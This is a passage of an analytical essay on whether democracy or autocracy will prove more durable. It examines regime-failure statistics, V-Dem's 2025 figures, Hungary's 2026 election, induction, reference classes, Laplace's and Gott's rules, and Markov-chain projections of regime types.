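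A study by Christopher Claassen linked falling public support for democracy to democratic decline. When Treisman reran it, the link held in weaker electoral democracies but disappeared in liberal ones. In Poland, Hungary and the United States, support had tended to rise as the quality of democracy fell. This removes one reason many people give for fearing for Western democracy, but it also means that a public that values democracy may not be able to prevent its decline.

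He finds that, foreign occupations aside, no democracy has failed with an income per head above about $26,000 or after more than 52 years. American income per head was $55,000 in 2018. But the $26,000 figure is only the income of the richest democracy to fail so far, and it has risen before. It currently comes from Hungary, which Freedom House and V-Dem count as having failed in 2018. The 52-year figure comes from Greece, where democracy failed in 1915.

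The ceiling also depends on how one classifies the United States. Polity coded it as no longer a democracy in 2020, but Treisman leaves this out because he thinks it contradicts Polity's criteria and earlier practice. He is probably right, since few other observers thought the country had become an autocracy that year. But if Polity's coding was correct, an event whose chance he estimated at one in 2,500 a year happened within two years of his estimate.

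Brownlee and Miao reach a similar conclusion. They find that since 2000 the annual risk of a military coup has fallen by 0.9 percentage points while the risk of a takeover by an elected leader has risen by 0.6, so democracies have become slightly safer overall. Rau and Stokes (2025), in *Reply to Fiscella*, put more weight on the increase. They see a distinct rise in democratic erosion over the past 25 years and regard it as "quite a different animal" from the earlier coups.

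This kind of erosion, called backsliding, often stops short of dictatorship. Brownlee and Miao counted a democracy as backsliding if its score on V-Dem's electoral index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by at least 0.1 at some point between 2000 and 2019. Of the 30 democratic spells that met this test, only eight broke down. Another 20 broke down without backsliding first. On these figures, backsliding is a poor predictor of breakdown. But they also cite research by Vanessa Boese and colleagues, going back to 1900, which found that more than two thirds of the democracies that backslid eventually broke down.

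Part of the difference may come from the cut-off date. A democracy that began backsliding in 2016 had only three years to fail before Brownlee and Miao stopped counting, which is another example of censoring. Mounk (2022) makes a similar objection in *The Danger Is Real*, though not in statistical terms. He thinks it was premature to list Hungary and the United States as survivors while the pressures on them continued. He also objects to treating democracy as a yes-or-no matter, since people can lose a good deal of freedom without their country becoming an autocracy.

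Ginsburg (2022), in *The Value of "Tyrannophobia"*, accepts that wealth protects democracies from outright failure but argues that the line between backsliding and breakdown is blurred. He also suggests that alarm about tyranny may help democracies survive. If so, a low failure rate doesn't prove that the alarm was unwarranted, and telling people to relax could cause more democracies to fail.

Brownlee and Miao replied in *A Quiet Consensus* (2022) that their critics mostly agree with them about the endurance of wealthy democracies. That seems fair, since Mounk himself says that wealth is still a powerful predictor of stability. The two sides disagree mainly about whether countries that are still backsliding should count as survivors, and about how much a democracy can harm its citizens and still be a democracy.

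### V-Dem's count for 2025

The figures in *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), look much worse for democracy. At the end of 2025 there were 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, down from a peak of 95 democracies in 2016. Autocracies now govern 74% of the world's people, up from 50% in 2005. For the first time in over fifty years, V-Dem does not classify the United States as a liberal democracy, although it still counts the country as an electoral one.

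Population figures changed much more than country counts because a few of the countries that switched regime type were huge. Treisman notes that, in V-Dem's data, 19 autocracies became democracies between 2000 and 2020, while 15 democracies became autocracies. But the new autocracies, which include India, had almost two billion people, and the new democracies had about 370 million. Nord and colleagues find that the average country is as democratic as it was in 1995, but the level of democracy experienced by the average person is back to where it was in 1978. The number of countries is the right measure for estimating how likely a democracy is to fail, while population better shows how many people are affected and, to some extent, where power lies.

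There could be anywhere from 74 to 95 democracies, because Nord and colleagues put 21 countries in a "grey zone" close to the line between democracy and autocracy. According to Democracy Without Borders, Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Zambia fell below the line in 2025, while Guyana, Mongolia and Nigeria rose above it. Three losses among 87 democracies would be a high annual failure rate, about 3.4%. But at least five of the six countries are in the grey zone, so most of these moves could be measurement error.

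V-Dem's steering committee describes the data more calmly than the report does. In the dataset's release statement, the committee says most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015, though more had declined than improved. But it confirms an exceptional fall in the United States, from 0.75 to 0.57 on the liberal democracy index, with a plausible range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the new score. Only 36 of more than 25,000 yearly scores since 1789 reflect a larger one-year drop.

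Most of the American decline is in limits on the president, the rule of law and freedom of expression. V-Dem updates its scores for election quality only in election years, so the 2025 figures reflect the 2024 election, and the effect of the 2026 midterms will appear in the next edition. The American score fell by 24% on V-Dem's index between 2024 and 2025, but by less than 4% on Freedom House's and less than 3% on the Economist Intelligence Unit's, according to figures Pew Research Center collected.

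### Can experts see a decline that is not there?

Indices like V-Dem's rely on experts, whose ratings may be influenced by gloomy news. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2023) used indicators that require little judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade. The gap between these indicators and expert ratings could exist because experts have become stricter, or because leaders have learned to undermine democracy in ways that simple indicators miss, for example by having friendly businessmen buy newspapers. Little and Meng think expert bias explains at least part of the gap, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out a major decline that only expert judgement can detect.

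This is hard to settle with election results alone, because elections can remain competitive while civil liberties shrink. A government can intimidate judges and journalists for years and still lose office. As a compromise, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues estimated in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* what scores the experts' indices would give if they depended only on easily observable features of each country. They still found some backsliding, but it started later and was milder than in some of the original indices. This is probably the best available estimate of the global trend before 2025, though we can't use it to check whether the experts are right about the United States since then.

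### Hungary's election

In March 2026, V-Dem still classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy, a state that holds multiparty elections but does not meet the standards of democracy. On 12 April, voters removed Viktor Orbán after sixteen years in power. PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026) reports that the opposition party Tisza won 53% of the vote and 138 of the 199 seats, on a record turnout of 79.5%. *Hungary election* (Sasipornkarn and Janjevic, 2026) reports that Orbán conceded defeat.

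The result makes it harder to classify Hungary as a democratic failure. If Hungary had become an autocracy by 2018, then a democracy failed at an income of $26,000, and the autocracy that replaced it ended peacefully about eight years later. But what people mostly mean by democracy is that the opposition can win and the government leaves when it loses. If Hungary was a badly damaged democracy all along, Brownlee and Miao were right to count it as a survivor, and Treisman's income ceiling is lower than he thought. The vote alone can't decide between these readings, because autocrats sometimes lose elections they expected to win.

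It also doesn't show that Hungary has recovered. CIVICUS's *Hungary's new opportunity for democracy* predicts that dismantling Orbán's system will be long and difficult, and Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) questions how far voters rejected his model of government as well as Orbán himself. Tisza has enough seats to change the constitution without any other party's support. Orbán's party won the same power in 2010 and used it to write a new constitution.

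## Does an unbroken past record justify confidence?

An unbroken record justifies confidence only if there is reason to think that its causes still operate. The argument from past collapses relies partly on the fact that every past dictatorship ended, which is nearly a tautology, and partly on the democracies' victories in the great international contests of the twentieth century. Those contests could have gone the other way, so the victories are evidence of something, but it is hard to say what they show or how strongly they show it.

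### Hume's problem and Russell's chicken

Philosophers call the step from observed cases to unobserved ones induction. In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume concluded that no argument could justify it. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* sets out his reasoning as a dilemma. Every induction relies on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic alone cannot establish that principle, because nature could change its course without contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from experience already assumes it.

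Premise 3 of the argument from past collapses, that the future will resemble the past, is Hume's principle applied to politics. Bertrand Russell argued in a 1912 chapter, *On Induction*, that past success cannot justify this principle. We have experience of "past futures", he wrote, but not of "future futures", and whether the two are alike is exactly what we want to know. His argument applies to an optimist who might defend the premise by pointing out that people who predicted in 1950 that the Soviet Union would not last were right. The same chapter has the best-known example of an induction that goes wrong, in which a man feeds a chicken every day of its life until he wrings its neck.

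Hume's problem of induction is not much use to a forecaster, because it applies equally to every prediction based on past experience. It casts as much doubt on tomorrow's sunrise as on the eventual fall of North Korea's government, and nobody thinks those two predictions are equally safe. Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken, fed every day by the man who eventually kills it, is more instructive. The chicken's prediction failed because it did not know why the man was feeding it. More days of data would not have helped, since each one would have made the chicken more confident and brought it closer to its death.

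### Why some inductions are better than others

Norton (2003) bases a general account of induction on this point in *A Material Theory of Induction*. From some samples of bismuth that melt at 271°C, we infer that all bismuth does, and from some samples of wax that melt at 91°C, we infer that all wax does. The two inferences have the same form, but chemists rely on the first without hesitation, while the second is wrong.

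The two cases differ because samples of an element such as bismuth are generally alike in their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a generic name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton argues that every sound induction depends on some fact of this kind about its own subject, and that no universal rule can replace such facts. Restricting induction to things that are "uniform" in the relevant way would not solve the problem, because nobody can say what "uniform" means there without mentioning bismuth and wax or giving a circular definition.

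Norton's theory does not fully answer Hume. We learn the fact that justifies one induction through other inductions, which depend on further facts, and Norton admits that it is unclear where the chain ends. But a forecaster can still use the theory to look for the fact that would justify projecting a particular trend and check whether it holds, rather than ask how reliable it is to project trends in general. If that fact looks doubtful, the forecaster knows what further evidence to collect.

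Autocracies seem to differ too much for us to generalize easily from one to another. Monarchies have been far more durable than military regimes, so the fall of a junta in Argentina is weak evidence about whether the Saudi monarchy will fall. To generalize from one to the other, we need a cause of collapse that both share, such as a ruler's dependence on officers who might change sides, and a reason to expect that cause to last.

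Sitaker (2021), in *Is liberal democracy's stability conditioned on historical conditions that no longer obtain?*, tries to identify one such cause for democracy. Sitaker argues that the losers of an election usually accept the result because the larger side would probably also win a fight. This holds where numbers decide wars, as with Greek foot soldiers or conscripts with rifles, but not where a few well-equipped fighters can beat a crowd, as medieval knights could. Sitaker worries that surveillance and precision weapons are bringing those conditions back. The argument oversimplifies the history, since Napoleon's mass army served an emperor, but it is still better than pointing at a trend because evidence could disprove it.

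### Which past cases count?

Estimating a regime's chance of failing requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases to treat as comparable. Every regime belongs to many such classes, and their failure rates differ. Here are three classes for the Saudi monarchy, using rates from earlier in this report.

| Reference class | Annual failure rate | Alive after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| All autocratic regimes since 1946 | 4.9% | 8% |
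| Monarchies, as Kailitz and Stockemer estimate | 3.6% | 16% |
| Monarchies, as Geddes and colleagues estimate | 2% | 36% |

A record can look unbroken because the reference class was drawn too narrowly. The six Gulf monarchies have all been independent since 1971, and apart from Iraq's seven-month occupation of Kuwait, none has lost power in a combined total of about 330 years. But this record is questionable evidence, because the class includes only monarchies that still exist. A slightly wider class, oil-rich monarchies in the Middle East and North Africa, also includes Iraq, Libya and Iran, whose kings fell in 1958, 1969 and 1979.

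Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of this problem also arise when probability is interpreted as a personal degree of belief, or in other ways, instead of as a frequency. Someone who reports a 20% degree of belief that the Saudi monarchy will fall still has to say which facts about the monarchy that figure takes into account.

The reference class problem is less serious for someone who makes many forecasts. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical methods can reduce it efficiently when we predict many cases together, although they cannot solve it for a single case. If two forecasters disagree about 500 regimes, for example, we can wait and see whose numbers were closer. So a failure rate can be a good guide to how many autocracies will fall in the next decade and still be a poor guide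 to a single case, such as whether Saudi Arabia's regime will fall or whether democracy will outlast autocracy.

### Five thousand years against two hundred

The choice of reference class matters most when the argument covers the longest span of history. Ben Garfinkel's *Is democracy a fad?* (2021) uses states in general as the class. Nearly all states in the past five thousand years have been dictatorships, and even the two centuries of democratic growth included a serious reversal. Garfinkel writes that no sensible person living a thousand years ago would have predicted democracy's rise.

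Two centuries is not long for a social trend. Garfinkel points to the Greek city-states, some of which came close to proper democracy for a couple of hundred years before it died out. Witch-hunting spread quickly in Europe from the early sixteenth century and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth. Other trends have lasted far longer. Egyptians mummified their dead for about three thousand years, and nothing has yet reversed the spread of Christianity and Islam. Garfinkel would bet against democracy on the trend alone, and he also has a separate argument about automation. If people and states still exist in a thousand years, he thinks there is roughly a four in five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live under proper democracy than today.

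One reply is that the right reference class is industrial states. Farming societies had landlords, peasants and very little schooling, and few countries will go back to that. Democracy is common among industrial states and normal among the rich ones outside the Gulf. The five thousand years would then be evidence mostly about a kind of society that is disappearing.

Another reply widens the class to include societies without states. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm held that until about twelve thousand years ago people lived in small, roughly egalitarian bands in which everyone joined in group decisions. If he was right, autocracy is the exception in the human past. But Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki have argued from archaeology and studies of living peoples that early foragers were often more settled, unequal and hierarchical than Boehm thought.

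Even within the age of states, "nearly all" may be too strong. According to a 2022 summary of David Stasavage's book *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, early forms of democracy were common where rulers had no bureaucracy and could not easily find out what people were growing, so they needed consent to collect taxes. Medieval Europe is the main example, while China and the Islamic world had strong central administrations and centuries of autocracy. This kind of government by consent falls well short of elections in which most adults can vote, so Garfinkel's count still holds if he means modern democracy. But the count is then weaker evidence that people in states naturally end up under dictators.

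Garfinkel could rightly object that foraging bands are not states. But someone who excludes bands because they are too unlike modern countries should explain why the kingdom of Ur is similar enough to include. I don't think the count can settle this. We need to know why bands, farming kingdoms and industrial countries tended to be governed differently, and once we know that, the count adds little.

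The figure of four in five is also weak because it depends on how often trends that have lasted two centuries reverse, and Garfinkel gives examples but no rate. Estimating that rate would require a large list of past trends, good and bad, long and short, and even then historians are less likely to have noticed the short ones. Without such a list, it would be wiser to stay closer to even odds. Garfinkel's scepticism about a two-hundred-year trend is still justified, and it counts just as much against anyone who is confident the trend will continue.

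### One event or many?

About ten communist governments fell between 1989 and 1991, from East Germany to Mongolia. Most fell because the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev would no longer send troops to save them, and each collapse showed people in the next country that this was true. Counting them as ten separate failures of dictatorship is a bit like concluding that houses are very likely to catch fire because ten on one street burned down in the same fire.

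The communist collapses were not quite a single event, however. Yugoslavia and Albania had broken with Moscow decades earlier, and their communist regimes collapsed anyway, while those in China, Vietnam and Cuba survived. Dissent's *Democracies* instead treats the collapses as part of a larger process that began in southern Europe in the mid-1970s and also reached Latin America and parts of Africa and Asia. That would reduce several dozen cases to one wave, which probably lumps too much together, since Portugal's dictatorship fell after long colonial wars and Argentina's junta after it lost the Falklands.

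Statisticians have a formula for how much information linked cases contain. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two cases, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always turn out the same way, then *n* cases are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. With an invented correlation of 0.8, ten regimes are worth about 1.2. Weak links matter too when there are many cases. A hundred regimes with a correlation of only 0.1 are worth about nine, and at that correlation no number of regimes, however large, is worth more than ten.

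Links between democracies have the same effect. Many of today's democracies developed under American protection, so their survival partly reflects that one shared cause, and a change in the United States could endanger many of them at once.

### Laplace's rule of succession

How confident should a run of successes make us? The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave an answer in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, which he published in 1814. Take an event with a fixed but unknown chance of success. Before seeing any results, treat every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the probability of success next time is

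(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If each trial has a chance *θ* of success, the probability of *n* successes in a row is *θ*ⁿ, so we weight each possible value of *θ* by *θ*ⁿ. The weighted average of *θ* is then the integral of *θ*ⁿ⁺¹ from 0 to 1 divided by the integral of *θ*ⁿ over the same range, which is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The usual list of great contests between democracies and autocracies has three entries, the two world wars and the Cold War, and democracies won all three. Laplace's rule of succession gives them a 4/5 chance of winning the next, compared with 101/102, or 99%, if they had won 100 independent contests. The chance of losing the next is therefore 20% after three wins and 1% after 100. The chance of winning all of the next three, which is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 4) after *n* straight wins, is 57% after three wins and 97% after 100.

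With so few cases, the starting assumption also has a large effect. Henderson describes a more general rule in which *k* measures how strongly we initially expect an even split. For two outcomes and an unbroken run of *n* wins, the estimated chance of another win is (*n* + *k*) / (*n* + 2*k*), and Laplace's rule is the version with *k* = 1. Raising *k* from 0.5 to 5 lowers the estimate from 88% to 62% after three wins, but only from 99.5% to 95% after 100.

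Even the three wins are open to dispute. In 1914 women could not vote in national elections in Britain, France or most American states, so the main Western allies were not yet democracies if a democracy must give most adults the vote. They fought alongside the Russian Tsar against Germany, which had an elected parliament. The Soviet Union, a dictatorship, was among the winners of the Second World War and did most of the fighting on land against Hitler. In the Cold War, the American side included many dictators and, from the 1970s, had China's tacit support. *The Cultural Contradictions of Democracy*, in The American Interest, notes that many people doubt that democracy was the only or the main reason for the West's success.

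The list also comes from people who already knew the results. It leaves out Sparta's defeat of Athens, the fall of France in 1940 and the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Perhaps those were not contests between systems, or were too small to count, but nobody wrote down the criteria beforehand. And since the United States was on the winning side all three times, we may have only one observation, about a very large and rich country with an ocean on either side. One win out of one gives a probability of 2/3. Keeping all three wins and adding a single defeat gives 4/6, which is the same.

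Laplace recognized the formula's limits. He used it to calculate that after five thousand years of sunrises, the odds of another were 1,826,214 to one, but added that they were incomparably better for someone who understands what makes the sun rise. He also wrote that in a game where the players change the coin at every throw, "the past can shed no light upon the future".

There are signs that the coin does change in politics. Larry Diamond (2020), writing in the *Journal of Democracy*, divided the years from 1976 to 2019 into four periods of eleven years. About 14% of democracies failed in the first period, under 11% in each of the next two and 18% in the last. As a rough annual rate, that is a fall from 1.4% to 1% and then a rise to 1.8%. Some of the movement could be chance, but a rule in which the order of the results makes no difference cannot register a rise at the end at all. (The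 same difficulty returns, under the name of stationarity, in more elaborate statistical models.)

### Gott's rule for things that already exist

Laplace's rule requires a series of trials, but the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed one that requires only the current age of the thing being predicted. He thought of it at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that if nothing was special about the timing of his visit, it had a 50% chance of falling in the middle half of the Wall's life. At the start of that middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life would be over, so its remaining life would be three times its age. At the end, its remaining life would be a third of its age. He therefore gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down twenty years later.

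If we treat modern democracy as 200 years old, the 50% interval for how much longer it will last is about 67 to 600 years. The 95% interval, which uses 1/39 and 39 instead of 1/3 and 3, is about 5 to 7,800 years. More generally, something of age *T* lasts at least another *y* years with probability *T* / (*T* + *y*). This formula gives democracy an 80% chance of lasting another 50 years and a 17% chance of lasting another thousand. The 83% chance that it ends within a thousand years is close to Garfinkel's four in five, although he was predicting a decline, not an end. The formula gives autocracy, at five thousand years old, an 83% chance of lasting another thousand.

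But the answer depends on when democracy began, which is disputed. If democracy requires votes for women, it began no earlier than New Zealand's reform of 1893, and the 50% interval shrinks to between 44 and 399 years. If it began in Athens, the interval's lower bound is more than 800 years.

The rule also ignores everything we know except the age. It gives a woman of ninety an even chance of living to 180. It gives a one-year-old regime a 50% chance of ending within the next year, although even military regimes, the most fragile type, end at a rate of about 13% a year. For the Saudi monarchy it gives a 65% chance of another 50 years, well above any figure in the table. That could be right, because regimes that have lasted a long time tend to be the durable ones, but Gott's rule uses no evidence about monarchies that would help us tell.

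Gott later tested the 95% formula on all 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993. With one case still undecided, it had succeeded for 94.55% of them. The success is real but limited. If we pick a date without regard to events and look at everyone in office, about 95% of them should be in the middle 95% of their time in power, roughly by definition. That does not make the formula sensible for a given leader. It would give a president a week into a fixed five-year term a 97.5% chance of being gone within nine months. The physicist Carlton Caves, in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), grants the idea a "grain of truth" but denies that it has the universal predictive power Gott claims for it.

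We may also not be looking at democracy at an ordinary moment. Gott happened to be on holiday in Berlin, whereas people ask how long democracy will last mainly when they are worried about it or when it has just had a victory.

### Who is left to tell the story

Much of the literature on the durability of democracy comes from the United States and Britain, where democracy has survived. If twenty new republics each had a 2% chance of failing every year, two or three would probably be left after a century. Citizens of those republics who applied Laplace's rule to their hundred years without a failure would estimate an annual risk of about 1%, half the true figure. The surviving republics would have the same record if the risk had been 3%, but there would probably be fewer of them.

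Researchers can correct this bias for individual countries by also counting the democracies that failed, including Germany's Weimar Republic, the Spanish republic that Franco destroyed and Chile before 1973. Datasets that follow every regime from its beginning do this. But the choice of starting date can bring the bias back. Anyone who measures the stability of rich democracies "since the Second World War" starts just after democracy's worst period, already knowing how the later decades turned out.

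No dataset can correct for the fact that democracy as a whole survived, because there is only one world history. If Germany had won the Second World War, its historians might now describe liberal democracy as a brief experiment that failed in the 1930s, and they could cite a long list of collapsed democracies as evidence.

The older record probably has the opposite bias. Historians know most about states that kept written records, and Stasavage argues that a government that listed its subjects and their harvests could manage without their consent. Communities that governed themselves by assembly and kept few accounts are easier to miss, so autocracy may look more common over those five thousand years than it was.

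## What does a statistical model of the record predict?

Klimm's model of two centuries of Polity scores predicts a lasting mixture of regimes. It predicts that in the long run about 46% of countries will be full democracies, with the top score of +10, about 28% will be autocracies, and 26% will be partial democracies. Full democracy will be the most common type but will never reach a majority. Countries will keep changing from one type to another, but the shares will hold steady because gains and losses will cancel out.

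This goes further than Laplace's rule because it accounts for how democratic each country is today and what replaces a regime that falls. But like Laplace's rule, it assumes that the probabilities behind the past record will stay the same, which statisticians call stationarity. This assumption is premise 3 of the argument from past collapses, in a form that researchers can partly test.

### A version with three types of regime

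The model is a Markov chain, so a country's chance of moving to a given state next year depends only on its state this year. Klimm explains the idea with three states and deliberately unrealistic probabilities.

| This year | Autocracy next year | Mixed next year | Democracy next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Mixed | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Democracy | 0% | 10% | 90% |

Suppose that a hundred countries start out as 10 autocracies, 60 mixed regimes and 30 democracies. A year later, 7 of the 10 autocracies are still autocracies and 24 of the mixed regimes have joined them, which makes 31. Repeating the calculation gives these numbers:

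| Year | Autocracies | Mixed regimes | Democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| 1 | 31 | 35 | 34 |
| 2 | 36 | 27 | 37 |
| 3 | 36 | 24 | 40 |
| Long run | 29 | 21 | 50 |

The number of autocracies rises sharply at first, because a mixed regime is four times as likely to become an autocracy as to become a democracy. It then falls back, because countries that become democracies rarely stop being democracies.

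In the long run, each type gains as many countries as it loses each year. The shares of autocracies, mixed regimes and democracies are *a*, *m* and *d*. Autocracies lose 30% of their number each year and gain 40% of the mixed regimes, so 0.3*a* = 0.4*m*. Democracies lose 10% of their number and gain 10% of all other countries, so 0.1*d* = 0.1*a* + 0.1*m*. The shares add up to 1, so *a* = 2/7, *m* = 3/14 and *d* = 1/2. (The fractions Klimm prints for this example, 5/16, 3/16 and 8/16, are slightly off.) Any starting mix leads to the same long-run shares. Even then, five countries in every hundred become democracies each year and five others stop being democracies.

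Now suppose that dictators become harder to remove, so that both rates of exit from autocracy halve, to 10% and 5%, and nothing else changes. The long-run shares become about 44% autocracies, 17% mixed regimes and 39% democracies. Democracies last as long as before, but there are eleven fewer per hundred countries because fewer autocracies turn into democracies to replace the ones that fail. If both rates fell to zero, every country would eventually become an autocracy, however rarely democracies failed.

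### Estimating the real probabilities

Klimm's full model uses the 21 Polity scores, from −10 to +10, instead of three states. It replaces the invented percentages with 21 × 21 = 441 probabilities, estimated from the yearly scores of 193 countries between 1800 and 2018.

The obvious way to estimate them is to count. If countries at +5 moved to +6 in four years out of every hundred, the probability of that move is 4%. But some moves, such as from −10 straight to −1, have never happened, and counting would make them impossible. Klimm therefore uses a Bayesian estimate, which starts by treating all 21 outcomes as equally likely and then updates on the data. In practice this means adding 1/21 to every count:

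*p*ᵢⱼ = (*n*ᵢⱼ + 1/21) / (*n*ᵢ + 1)

Here *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of observed moves from score *i* to score *j*, and *n*ᵢ is the number of yearly observations that start at score *i*. Laplace's rule works the same way, with two outcomes and 1 added to each count. If countries had spent a combined 500 years at some score without making a particular jump, the estimated probability of that jump in a given year would be about one in 10,500.

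The estimates agree with the other evidence that mixed regimes are the least durable. A country at 0 has a 78% chance of keeping its score for another year, compared with 97.5% at −10. Small changes in score are usually the most likely, but there are exceptions. A country at +2 has a 1.4% chance of dropping straight to −9, as Guatemala did in 1898 when Manuel Estrada Cabrera set up a dictatorship.

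Adding 1/21 everywhere also guarantees that no regime in the model can be permanent. Klimm presents the lasting mixture of regimes as evidence against a universal "end of history", but the method partly builds in that result. Using the raw counts instead raises the long-run share of full democracies by only about 2.5 percentage points. Still, a model like this cannot show whether some future regime, democratic or totalitarian, might last forever.

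### More autocracies until 2063

In Klimm's projection, the share of autocracies rises to 34% in 2063 and then declines towards 28%. Full democracies increase throughout and overtake autocracies in 2070. Autocracies increase at first for the same reason as in the three-state example. The world had many partial democracies in 2018, and in the short term these are more likely to become autocracies than to become full democracies.

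The dates are only approximate. Klimm warns against reading the results as exact forecasts and says they indicate orders of magnitude. In the model, the world takes about 400 years to get within one percentage point of the long-run shares, so even if the model is right, the 46% applies to a time centuries from now.

Events since 2018 fit the pessimistic half of the projection. Nord and colleagues list 44 countries becoming more autocratic in 2025 and 18 becoming more democratic, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005. The predicted steady rise in full democracies looks more doubtful, since Italy and the United Kingdom are among the latest additions to the list of countries becoming more autocratic. But V-Dem's scale differs from Polity's, and seven years is a short period for testing the projection.

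### What the lifetimes measure

To estimate how long regimes last, Klimm simulated 100,000 countries that started as full democracies (+10) and 100,000 that started as full autocracies (−10). Half of the democracies had become autocracies after 244 years, and half of the autocracies had become democracies after 69 years.

The 69-year figure describes autocratic spells, which end only when a country's score rises above 0. One spell can include several autocratic regimes, so the figure is compatible with the 14-year median for single regimes and does not mean that a dictatorship lasts 69 years. The figure is well above the median of 23 or 28 years for autocratic spells since 1946, probably because Klimm's simulated countries all start from the most closed kind of autocracy, while many real ones start much closer to the middle.

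The median of 244 years for democracies is generous for a different reason. The simulation counts a full democracy as surviving until its score drops below 0, so a country that slid from +10 to +1 would still count. The median would be shorter with the usual threshold of +6.

The spread around both medians is also wide, with standard deviations of 62 years for autocracies and 310 years for democracies. About one full autocracy in a hundred lasts longer than 287 years. If there are twenty full autocracies today, the model gives roughly a one in five chance that at least one will still not be a democracy in the 2310s.

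### How well Klimm's checks support the model

Klimm estimated the probabilities from data starting in 1800, 1850, 1900 and 1950, and the long-run share of full democracies came out at around 50% each time. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four estimates include the years since 1950, when there were many more countries to score. A better check uses three separate periods: before the Second World War, the Cold War and the years since 1990. Full democracy is the most common outcome in all three, but the model predicts a more autocratic future from the pre-war data than from the data since 1990. The ranking is therefore fairly robust, but the percentages depend more on the period used.

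The ranking also stays the same when Klimm groups the scores into seven or three bins. With V-Dem's electoral index instead of Polity, the most common outcome is the second-highest category rather than the highest, and a substantial minority of countries still end up with low scores.

To test what would have happened if the Soviet Union had not collapsed, Klimm removes all the post-Soviet states from the data, which raises the long-run share of full democracies from 46% to 47%. This is a poor test because it removes the dictatorships of Central Asia along with the Baltic democracies, and leaves in Poland, Hungary and the other countries that Moscow would presumably have gone on controlling. The other counterfactual is more sensible. Klimm gives twelve countries at the centre of the Arab Spring a score of +10 from 2011 onwards, which raises the share to 51%. Twelve countries becoming full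 democracies at once would be an enormous event, so a change of five percentage points suggests that no single recent episode drives the result.

Klimm also tested whether a country's scores before the current one help to predict its next one. The version without this memory did better on two standard statistical criteria, which weigh a model's fit to the data against its complexity. However, a chain that uses one extra year has 8,820 free probabilities instead of 420, all estimated from only about 17,000 yearly scores. If the criteria count every one of those probabilities, the version without memory would probably score better even if earlier scores mattered. That version treats a country that has been at +6 for sixty years like one that reached +6 last year after a coup, and the test gives little reason to think that this is right.

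The largest problem may be that the chain uses the same probabilities for every country. It implies that, over enough centuries, Oman and Switzerland would both spend 46% of their years as full democracies, which is hard to believe. When Klimm estimates the chain separately for each country with at least 150 years of data, Oman, Iran and China have mostly autocratic futures, while Switzerland, New Zealand and Canada have mostly democratic ones. But these estimates largely repeat each country's own past, so they aren't good forecasts either.

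Klimm acknowledges several of these limits. The model leaves out countries' influence on one another, as in the 1930s and at the end of the Cold War. It probably also overestimates moves towards democracy, because the data come mostly from two centuries of rapidly rising income. If income makes countries democratic, the probabilities depend on future growth, so a forecaster would have to predict growth too.

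### Breaks in the frequency of breakdown

Djuve and colleagues tested more directly whether the risk of breakdown has been constant. They calculated how often regimes, including democracies, broke down in each year from 1789 to 2016, and looked for dates when the average changed.

Suppose that 10, 12, 9, 11, 4, 3, 5 and 4 percent of regimes end in eight successive years. If we assume a constant average of 7.25, the total error, measured as the sum of squared distances from the average, is 91.5. If we allow the average to change after the third year, the error falls to about 46. If it changes after the fourth year instead, the error is 7, so that is the best place for a break.

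Djuve and colleagues used a Bayesian version of this idea. The computer tries many combinations of break dates and averages, and spends more time on those that fit the data well. For each year, this gives the probability that the world was in a given period, which also shows how certain each break date is. The researchers have to set the number of breaks themselves, so they tried two to five, and four fitted best.

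| Period | Breakdowns | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 1798–1881 | Frequent | Napoleonic wars, revolutions of 1848, Latin American coups |
| 1881–1913 | Rare | Peace among the European powers, colonial expansion |
| 1913–1995 | Frequent | World wars, decolonisation, Cold War and its end |
| Since 1995 | Rare | |

In a typical year between 1880 and the First World War, 1% to 5% of regimes broke down, compared with about 20% in 1848.

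These breaks do not refute Klimm's model outright, because even a chain with fixed probabilities can produce more changes in some periods than in others. Mixed regimes change their scores far more often than full autocracies, so turnover rises whenever there are more mixed regimes. Showing that the probabilities themselves changed requires comparing similar regimes in different periods.

Djuve and colleagues estimate separately for each period how income, growth and the level of democracy affect the risk of breakdown. In the two quiet periods combined, doubling a country's income is associated with roughly 22% lower odds of breakdown, compared with 9% in the two turbulent ones. This gap is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance rather than a real change in how regimes work. In every period, the estimates show a greater risk for countries with mixed regimes,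 low incomes or slow growth, although the data for 1798–1881 are too thin to establish any of the three effects.

Djuve and colleagues find breaks around 1960 and 1981 for coups alone, and around 1848 and 1917 for popular uprisings. None of these matches the four dates for breakdowns in general, which suggests that the total combines several processes with separate histories. Coups have become rare since 1981, but uprisings became more common in the two decades before 2016, so a forecaster cannot assume that a decline in one means a decline in the other.

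For forecasts made today, the lull since 1995 matters most. If it has continued, failure rates from the whole period since 1946 will overstate how many regimes will fall. If the true annual rate is now 3% instead of 4.9%, for example, 40% of regimes would survive thirty years instead of 22%. But the previous lull lasted only 32 years and ended with the First World War, and nobody could have detected the 1913 break using data that stopped in 1912.

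### The regimes that are stable have changed

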